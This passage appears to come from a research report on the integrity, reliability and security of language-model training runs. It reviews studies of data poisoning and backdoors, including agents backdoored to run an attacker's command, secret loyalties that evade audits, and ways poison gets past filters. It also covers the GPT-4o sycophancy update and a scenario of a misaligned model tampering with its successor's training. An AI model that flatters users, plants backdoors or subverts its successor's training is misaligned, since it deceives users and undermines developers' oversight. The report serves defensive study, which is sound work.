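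The definition also excludes some bias that people object to. Chinese rules on generative AI publicly require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company that follows them has made no secret or unauthorised change, however slanted the answers. The same slant in an American model would be a failure of integrity if somebody had added it without the developer's knowledge. A change made by a foreign government's agent inside the company would clearly be a failure, since it would be both secret and unauthorised. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects several governments to have such agents in the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

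Some artists poison training data in protest. In January 2024 a team at the University of Chicago led by Ben Zhao released Nightshade, a program that alters pictures in ways people hardly notice. An image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs begins to draw cats when asked for dogs. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could spoil a model's response to a particular prompt. The team said it wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would pay for licences. In January 2026 a group called Poison Fountain urged website owners to protest in a similar way, by feeding corrupted text to AI crawlers.

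An artist has every right to alter her own picture, and she may say that the only unauthorised act was the developer's copying. The tool is public, but she doesn't label the altered pictures, so the change is secret from the developer. People disagree about whether it is harmful. Even if the artist did nothing wrong, the model has lost integrity, because somebody planted behaviour that the developer could not see, and a user who asks for a dog gets a cat.

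Some changes to a model are unintended. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too. The effect occurs when both models start from the same base. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor, also passed on through lists of numbers, that made a model answer in German when the user gave a certain name. Unexpectedly, the backdoor depended on clean lists being mixed in with the poisoned ones. Without clean lists, even twenty times as much poisoned data produced German in at most 4 per cent of replies.

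If a developer accidentally passes a preference for owls from one model to another, nobody has hidden anything and the developer approved the data, so this is better treated as a failure of reliability. If someone chose the first model in order to pass the preference on, it is subversion. The resulting weights could be identical in both cases. Integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense therefore depends partly on a model's history, and inspecting the weights cannot fully establish it. This matters more as developers train on text from other models, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

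### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, made in most earlier research on poisoned pretraining data, that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. That assumption was reassuring because a percentage of a very large dataset is a lot of text. The experiment, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest of its kind at the time.

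The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

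The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

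The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made practically no difference to the attack's success.

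A possible reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so few batches weaken the planted association. A cookery assistant trained to bring up pancakes when it sees the words "blue teapot" could train on a million ordinary conversations about soup without unlearning that response. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text.

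The team then trained a model to do something more complex than break down, which was to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an open series of research models. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoored model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests.

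Fine-tuning gave similar results. One planted behaviour made the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning data held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the switch to German passed an 80 per cent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at both dataset sizes.

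Later clean training weakened the backdoors. When the researchers continued to train Pythia on ordinary text, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought the rate close to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by showing models German questions with English answers. Two thousand of these examples almost removed the backdoor from Pythia, and 100 brought the rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 per cent.

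That last test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew what they had planted and trained directly against it. A developer who does not know about the blue teapot will not write examples about it. However, Souly and colleagues did not show that an attack can survive all the training a commercial model goes through, and they state this clearly.

### What survives to the finished product

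In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

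The poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Size of model | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's work | Rare trigger that the attacker has to place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

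The figures look high because an attack counts as successful if it works once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8 per cent per attempt would produce a figure of 93 per cent. But an agent that works all day for thousands of people makes many attempts, and the attacker may need only one to succeed. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models.

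Later stages of clean training did surprisingly little to remove the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the largest model stood at 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference tuning and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. These results may differ from those of Souly and colleagues because of the kind of behaviour planted, the design of the poison or the fact that nobody trained against this particular backdoor.

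The amount of poison also differed greatly. By the study's own figures, 0.1 per cent of the data is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. A run with twenty times as much poison reached 0.8 per cent, which suggests that chance has a large effect on numbers this small. So 250 documents is not a universal threshold, though it was enough for one simple behaviour in models that had not yet been through the later stages of training.

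Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers train larger models on more. The experiment therefore does not show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data when the behaviour is complicated.

Neither team has tested a model near the size of a leading commercial one. Banerjee and Aarne write that the 250-document result suggests a small number of samples can poison models of any size. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was about 22 times the size of the smallest. The hypothetical commercial model in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, which has 5 trillion weights, is nearly 400 times the size of that largest model. Anthropic's account of the study says it is unclear how far the trend will hold, or whether it applies to more harmful behaviours.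 Assuming that the result extends to larger models is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has checked whether it does.

Both experiments put poisoned text directly into the dataset, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it there. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web pages. Souly and colleagues report an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia.

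### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are already happening outside the laboratory. As an example, they report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by putting malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The backdoor let users get past the model's safety rules.

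Banerjee and Aarne present this claim as an established fact, but the only source they cite is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an account by Marco Figueroa and Pliny. The claim therefore comes from the person who says he carried out the attack.

Confirming it would require showing both that the text was in the training data and that it caused the behaviour. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data. Pliny is well known for writing prompts that defeat the safety rules of many companies' models, so such a prompt might work on a model that had never seen it. A chatbot with web search could also have found the repositories while answering. The best test would be to train the same model without the text and compare the two, which only DeepSeek could do.

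The claim is plausible, given the results of poisoning experiments. But "successfully backdoored" is too strong for the evidence cited, which does not prove that a commercial model was poisoned.

### What a filter does to the attacker's sum

Developers filter their data before training, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, one in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to place 250 ÷ 0.001, or 250,000, documents. That is still a tiny fraction of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, which is what a model with 5 trillion weights would need at 20 tokens per weight.

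Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680. The lower figure may come from a mix-up of units. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, or 500 on average, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens, or 650 on average. Adding 500 and 650 gives 1,150, but only by counting every character as a token. With the study's own figure, the calculation comes out like this:

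| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must place | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00000042% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.000042% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 4.2 billion | 0.0042% |

The correction raises the attacker's costs by almost half, but this matters less to the argument than how one reads the table. Banerjee and Aarne conclude from the last column that even a very good filter lets enough poisoned text through. But the second column shows that the same filter multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. One person can put up 250 pages in a few weeks. A quarter of a million related pages would require many websites and give the developer, the hosting companies and the search engines many chances to notice a pattern. Anthropic makes a similar point, that attackers'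 main difficulty was always getting their text into the training data, rather than knowing how many examples they needed.

The calculation also assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but real filters look for particular features. If an attacker finds a style of writing that the filter misses, nearly all his documents will get through, and 250 may still be enough. If he guesses wrong, the filter may remove all 250,000. An insider who can read the filter's code doesn't have to guess, which is one reason to restrict access to the code.

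Some kinds of poison are hard for a filter to recognise, and a filter that misses them does not make the attacker's work harder. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the more effective poison design looked like ordinary prose and was harder to spot than the less effective one. Banerjee and Aarne describe a study called *Phantom Transfer* in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce.

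False alarms also limit the filter's usefulness. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of harmless text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens out of 100 trillion to remove a few hundred million harmful ones. A developer could accept this loss if the rejected text were a random sample, but much of it might come from minority languages. The table supports using filters, but not relying on one alone.

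### Finding a backdoor after training

Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. This advantage depends on the developer having kept the data and on how well anyone can examine a model.

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. Its researchers had noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples, and that a trigger produces recognisable patterns inside the model. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised, searches that text for possible triggers, and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts. In Microsoft's tests, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

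The scanner improves on guessing at triggers because the user does not need to know what the backdoor does. But it requires the model's weights, so a customer who only rents access to a model cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it might miss a backdoor that adds a different small flaw to every program the model writes. TrojAI's detectors had a similar weakness with unreliable backdoors.

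Secret loyalties are harder to find, even when narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with certain kinds of user. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that should not.

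They then audited the models through conversation alone, without looking at the weights. They used five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession. No technique revealed the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician it favoured, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 per cent. An automated auditing agent also failed to find the loyalty without the name. The tests were small, with 30 replies for each technique and model, but finding nothing in every test without the name is a fairly clear result.

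Auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden objective when they have more access. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed.

Lamerton and Roger also had a language model read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. This picked out poisoned examples even when they were only about 3 per cent of the data, or about three conversations per sample, though it made more mistakes as the share fell. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, only 1.6 tokens in every million were poisoned. If all the documents were of similar length, a random sample of 100 would contain a poisoned one about once in 6,000 tries. A developer worried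 about an attack on that scale would have to screen every document, and would again depend on a filter that recognises the poison.

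## Reliability: training runs and models that work as expected

Most problems a company has when training a language model are accidental. Chips break, programmers make mistakes, and changes that looked like improvements make the product worse. These are failures of reliability, which means consistently delivering the expected result. They can happen without any intruder or secret, so a model with perfect integrity can still be unreliable.

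A training run is reliable if it finishes and computes what its code specifies. A finished model is reliable if it behaves consistently, in the way people have reason to expect. A run that crashes every few hours can still produce an excellent model, because the software restarts from the last checkpoint. Badly chosen data can make a model unreliable even if the run never crashes.

Reliability also differs from performance. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly. If the five mistakes always concern Danish sales tax, its user can learn to check those answers, but if they are random and change each time she asks, she has to check everything, even though the score is the same. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which Pham and colleagues compared training runs that were identical except for tiny variations in how the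 computer did the arithmetic. Overall accuracy differed by up to 2.9 per cent between runs, but accuracy on a single class of inputs differed by up to 52.4 per cent.

### How often a large run breaks down

During training, thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) work on the same batch and combine their results at the end of each step. If one fails, the whole job usually has to stop and restart.

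Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of these stoppages. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight model on 16,384 GPUs, and over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, faults in the GPUs' fast memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54. The table's counts add up to 419, but it lists the 148 stops from faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent of the total when the correct figure is 35.3. The mistake carries over into the text, where the share of unexpected stops caused by GPU problems is given as 58.7 per cent instead of 64.

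The run had 419 unexpected stops in 54 days (1,296 hours), or one about every 3.1 hours on average. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give 2.78 hours for the same run and attribute all the stops to hardware. They get that figure by dividing the hours by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every 3.1 × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 hours, or about every 30 minutes. Newer figures from Meta cast some doubt on this estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs to a server, so the hardware or its management had improved. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs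 would stop every 50 minutes, but the paper gives an interval of 18 minutes, which implies nearly three times as many failures per server. Failures may grow faster than the number of chips, since a cluster of that size spreads over several buildings and needs a more complicated network, or the two figures may count different events.

With a failure every 18 minutes, the old way of restarting, which took up to ten minutes, left as little as eight minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Meta's engineers divided the GPUs into large groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failure stops one group while the rest continue. They report that this raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

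Stoppages like this are expensive, but they do little harm to the model because everyone can see that the run has stopped. During the Llama 3 run, only three needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest.

### Wrong numbers without an error message

A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong number without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 stops to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Both figures cover only the cases somebody noticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that training pushes chips close to their limits, which can expose weaknesses that factory tests missed.

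In the newer Meta job, 37 of 678 interruptions came from numerical problems or silent corruption. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive weights, out of two trillion in the model, had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which machine held those weights and found it was faulty.

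Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how machines that silently corrupt data affect the models trained on them. A cloud company lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

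One machine got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one part of the model, while others made no mistakes in the same test. The errors came in bursts. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was never more than 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss looked practically the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model drifted away about as quickly as the others. Ma and colleagues concluded that the error only starts the drift, and the training process amplifies it.

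They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the results were as good as on a healthy machine. But on one reading test, the loss jumped on three faulty machines. Two of the models had enough training left to recover. The third model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it got every question wrong.

As a comparison, Ma and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. The score on a mathematics test barely changed, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, but the two models gave different answers to 57 per cent of the questions. No faulty machine changed more than 42 per cent of the answers. Most answers were wrong either way, so the models could differ on many questions without either being right. Apart from the one ruined model, silent corruption did no more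 damage here than shuffling the data. This is reassuring about faulty chips but less so about fine-tuning, since a customer used to the original model would find the one trained on reordered data quite different.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one way, because each model trained entirely on a bad machine, whereas a real run might have one bad machine among thousands. It may also understate the problem, because the runs were short and the bad machines were ones that the tests had caught. Nobody knows how a bad machine that passes the tests behaves.

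A sudden jump in the loss can have many other causes, such as a strange batch of data, a learning rate that is too high or a bug. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses the term "loss spike" only for a jump from which the loss does not recover for some time. Developers usually go back to a checkpoint, skip the batches around the jump and continue, often without finding the cause. Some runs have few spikes, including Meta's training of Llama 3, where Meta never had to intervene to rescue the run.

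Doing every calculation twice to check it would double the computation, so researchers look for protection that requires less. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, watch for suspicious changes to the weights and recompute only the latest step when they see one. This works because intermittent faults seldom occur twice in a row. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, introduced faults into different parts of two small models. Faults did the most lasting damage in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model draws on. By recomputing those and checking the rest less thoroughly, they kept training close to normal while adding between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. Both studies used models with at most 1.3 billion weights.

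ByteDance has a method for finding a faulty machine. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers split them into six groups of four consecutive machines and rerun part of the job on each group. The run fails on the group from 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines so that each group contains every sixth one, and this time the run fails on the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is normal. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23 per cent of failures needed this method.

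### Why repeating a run can give different weights

Even if every chip works correctly, two training runs with the same data and code usually end with slightly different weights. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total.

A computer that correctly rounds every sum to three digits can get different answers when it adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, it might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

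Real chips keep more digits, but a training step involves a huge number of additions, and GPUs split them up to save time. On many systems, whichever part of the chip finishes first adds its result first, and that can vary from one run to the next. The order also depends on how many GPUs the developer uses and which version of a calculation the software picks as fastest. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model on four GPUs instead of two, before any further training, and some of its predicted words changed. With numbers stored in only four bits, a format that makes training cheaper, about 18 times as many predictions changed as with the usual 16 bits.

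In reinforcement learning, differences like these can distort what the model learns. One program typically generates the answers and another calculates the update. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that if the two programs give the same token different probabilities, training optimizes for a slightly different goal from the one the developers specified.

Deterministic training removes the variation. The developer fixes the random numbers and the order of the data and additions, and prevents the software from switching between versions of a calculation. Repeating the run on the same machines then gives weights that are identical to the last bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reproducibility, which it defines as identical results on different kinds of hardware. Reproducibility is harder because chips from different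 makers round differently even when they add in the same order.

Donaghy and colleagues got identical results on different chips by imposing one order of calculation and one set of rounding rules on every chip, including rules that the better chips would not otherwise need. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens this way, at about five times the normal cost, and anyone with an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can repeat a step. Rhyner and colleagues instead rely on the fact that order doesn't matter when nothing has to be rounded. The imaginary computer above, for example, would get 100.8 in any order if it kept four digits. Their software checks whether the chip has enough digits to avoid rounding and does a slower, exact calculation when it does not. Over 200 training steps, chips from AMD and Nvidia produced identical weights for an 8-billion-weight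 model.

It is hard to tell how far the large companies have gone in making training deterministic. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a run by a few steps after changing the code and check that the loss matches to the last bit. Meta's engineers used determinism more narrowly, to test machines. They ran the same short training job repeatedly on single machines, with some speed improvements switched off, and looked for any machine whose checkpoint differed from the others.

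Determinism lets engineers change one thing at a time. It does not make the arithmetic more accurate, since a deterministic run repeats its rounding errors and bugs exactly. After about 2,000 steps of an early OPEN-1B run, the gradients in the first part of the model grew out of control while the rest trained normally. Donaghy and colleagues replaced the possible causes one by one, including the attention code, the data sampler and the learning rate, but the problem remained. It disappeared when they replaced the layers that stored weights as small whole numbers. The spacing between the values those numbers represented had grown during training until the stored weights were mostly rounding error.

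### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A finished model's answers can also vary for mechanical reasons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that chatbots may answer the same question differently even when set to always pick the most likely word. Companies process many users' questions together, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the lab's finding that the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The lab rewrote the calculations and got identical output in 1,000 runs.

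Users are more likely to mind a change in a model's character than a slight change in its wording. OpenAI accidentally made such a change of character with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

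According to that account, the update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, and the model learned from this. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

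The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems of reliability and personality block future releases, even when the measurements look good.

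By OpenAI's account, no attacker was involved and the company had authorised every change, so this was not a failure of integrity. OpenAI did not mention any fault in the computation either. The model was still unreliable, even though it flattered people quite consistently, because users had reason to expect something else. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, and someone who asked about her business plan on Wednesday and again on Saturday could have got a sober assessment and then effusive praise, without knowing that the model had changed.

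The company's explanation is plausible and unusually frank, but outsiders could not check it because they had neither the feedback data nor the training code. The public would have seen much the same chatbot if a few thousand people had organised to reward flattering answers.

### When a fault looks like an attack

When Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner, it similarly said that either malicious activity or innocent failures could produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Sabotage and accidental faults can also look alike inside a training run. Meta's engineers traced the 32 runaway weights to a faulty machine, but an intruder with access to a checkpoint could have overwritten the same weights. When the loss becomes "not a number" (the marker a computer returns for an impossible calculation), Wan and colleagues list bad data, bugs and faulty chips as possible causes, any of which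 a saboteur could bring about deliberately.

A developer who cannot explain ordinary anomalies generally cannot rule out attacks on the computation. If repeating a step normally gives a slightly different result, a small difference is not evidence of tampering, and an attacker can hide within the usual variation. The machines that Ma and colleagues studied corrupted gradients by up to 5 per cent without visibly affecting the pretraining loss. Deliberate changes of that size could do far more harm than random ones, which mostly cancel out. After 10,000 steps, random errors of one unit each typically add up to about 100 units, while errors that all point the same way add up to 10,000. In a deterministic run, the developer can repeat a suspicious step on another machine, and any difference needs an explanation.

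Explaining every anomaly takes a lot of time, though, and most are accidents. Suppose one unexplained incident in 1,000 is an attack, and investigators wrongly suspect sabotage in 1 per cent of the innocent ones. They would falsely accuse about ten people or machines for each real attack. ByteDance removes suspect machines quickly, sometimes along with several healthy ones, and leaves the exact cause for later, because thousands of GPUs would otherwise stand idle. This is a reasonable way to keep the model sound, since going back to a good checkpoint and recomputing the steps correctly undoes the damage, whatever caused it. But an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password still has it after the machine is removed, so the developer should at least keep the bad checkpoint and the logs.

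Faults and attacks also tend to leave different patterns over time. A hardware fault stays with its machine, as Meta found when it traced 37 interruptions to seven machines. If the trouble follows a particular file, batch of data or employee's account onto healthy machines, a broken chip is not the cause. Trouble that stays on one machine is less conclusive, since someone who controls a server can make it look faulty. Random errors are also very unlikely to produce anything like the blue-teapot backdoor. When a model has learned something that specific, the developer should look for the cause in the data or the rewards. The cause may still be innocent, such as an accidental pattern like the one OpenAI found in its users' feedback.

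The argument fails for data poisoning, because a poisoned run may contain no anomaly to explain. The chips compute correctly and the loss falls smoothly. If the developer repeats the run deterministically with the same data, it will produce an identical model, including the backdoor.

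## Security: protecting a training run from attackers, and others from the run

Security is protection against people or systems that deliberately try to steal, alter or disrupt something. A check that catches most chip faults this month will probably catch most of them next month, because the faults don't change in response to the check. But someone who wants to plant a backdoor can find out what a check detects and do something else. A claim that a training run is secure therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker. A developer may have excellent protection against a stranger who posts malicious text on a website and almost none against the engineer who maintains the data filters.

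### Who might attack a training run

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. A state has money, specialists and zero-day exploits (ways into software that its makers don't yet know about). It can break in over the network, recruit an employee or go through a supplier. It might want to steal technology, weaken a rival's weapons, or plant flaws in the code that a rival's coding assistants write. But being discovered would harm the state diplomatically, and zero-day exploits are scarce, so it may not want to use one on a minor target.

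Insiders already have access that a state would have to gain. They may be foreign recruits, people with strong political beliefs or employees with a grudge, and they know which parts of the system nobody watches. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as only moderately likely, partly because the threat of prison deters people. In the United States, spying for a foreign government is clearly a crime, but prison is a less certain threat for an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave him. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer-crime law covers such a case.

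Executives are insiders whom fewer people can stop. They can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the review meant to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation to abuse this power would be greatest if one company suddenly got far ahead of the others. Junior engineers have much less authority, but they handle the data and the weights every day.

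Suppliers rarely want to harm their customers, so they are a security risk mainly because attackers can go through them. An attacker who can't break into a large developer's network may be able to break into the firm that sells it example conversations. A supplier's own misconduct is more likely to be ordinary cheating, such as letting a chatbot write answers that its experts were supposed to write.

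*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on fine-tuning by what the attacker can reach. Some attackers can only add examples to the data, and some can edit the weights directly. Others publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and wait for people to download it. A paying customer of a fine-tuning service can also be an attacker, because uploading data and looking at the results is sometimes enough. Li and colleagues also repeated published attacks on current models, and several worked badly. A backdoor that was supposed to carry over from one language to another failed completely in models with one to four billion weights. However, fine-tuning on only harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals, so a customer may do this damage without meaning to.

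Banerjee and Aarne's list also includes AI models. A model whose goals differed from its developers' might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. It would have the opportunity, since companies already use models to write code and intend to use them for AI research. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably lacked the ability but might soon acquire it.

They also include terrorists, whom they expect to manage only crude attacks on public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware and stolen weights than from a poisoned model. A fraudster could in principle poison a model to recommend shares he owns, but he could not be sure investors would follow its advice, and regulators watch for unusual trades.

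The known cases suggest a different ranking. An intern carried out the best-documented sabotage of a training run, and the people who attacked LiteLLM wanted passwords and data. But the public record includes only attackers who were caught, and a competent intelligence service would not be among them. There is little evidence for either ranking. A developer can still do a good deal to protect a run without knowing which is right, because a foreign recruit, a resentful engineer and a thief with an engineer's password all need the same permissions.

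### Protecting the data

A record of where each piece of data came from helps a developer respond to poisoning, though it does not prevent it. Suppose a researcher announces that somebody has been planting the blue-teapot text on a recipe site. A developer who kept the address and collection time of every page can find out within hours whether the crawler visited the site, and which models trained on its text. Without those records, the developer has to search trillions of tokens for text that looks like ordinary cookery writing. Banerjee and Aarne want the record for model-written text to name the model that wrote it, since hidden preferences like the one for owls pass most easily between models with the same base. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 94 studies, still lists data provenance among the problems that need research.

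Once the data are in storage, somebody could tamper with them. Write-once storage lets people add files but not alter or delete them. Copies in other locations help if a fire or an intruder destroys the originals, and software can regularly check the copies for differences. These measures don't help if the data were bad when they arrived. They also don't protect the data while developers clean, filter and rewrite them before training, and a malicious script could poison them at any of those stages. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to log every transformation. For purchased data, they suggest records of who handled the material at each stage, though they say suppliers need better ways to prove that such records are true.

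The filters also need protection. An attacker may be able to read a filter's code to get past it, or change the code to make the filter less accurate. If the filter is a small trained model, poisoning its training examples has the same effect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing a filter by planting samples that it should catch. If it normally misses two out of 200 and suddenly misses 30, someone should find out what changed. The developer also has to remove the planted samples that got through, or they will poison the model being trained. The test only covers kinds of poison that the developer already knows about.

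Companies can also divide the work on filters, so that one team looks for spam, another looks for hidden messages, and few people know the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this slows the teams down and could make the filters worse. It also gives more power to the few people who do know the whole system.

### What a hash can protect

A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. It protects a finished model against an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it.

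Imagine a model with only three weights, 12, 7 and 30. To get its fingerprint, the developer adds the first weight, twice the second and three times the third:

12 + 14 + 90 = 116

The developer publishes this number with the model. If an intruder changes the 30 to 29, a customer's computer gets 113 and rejects the file. (This toy version is easy to fool, since the weights 14, 6 and 30 also give 116. A real hash is built to prevent that.)

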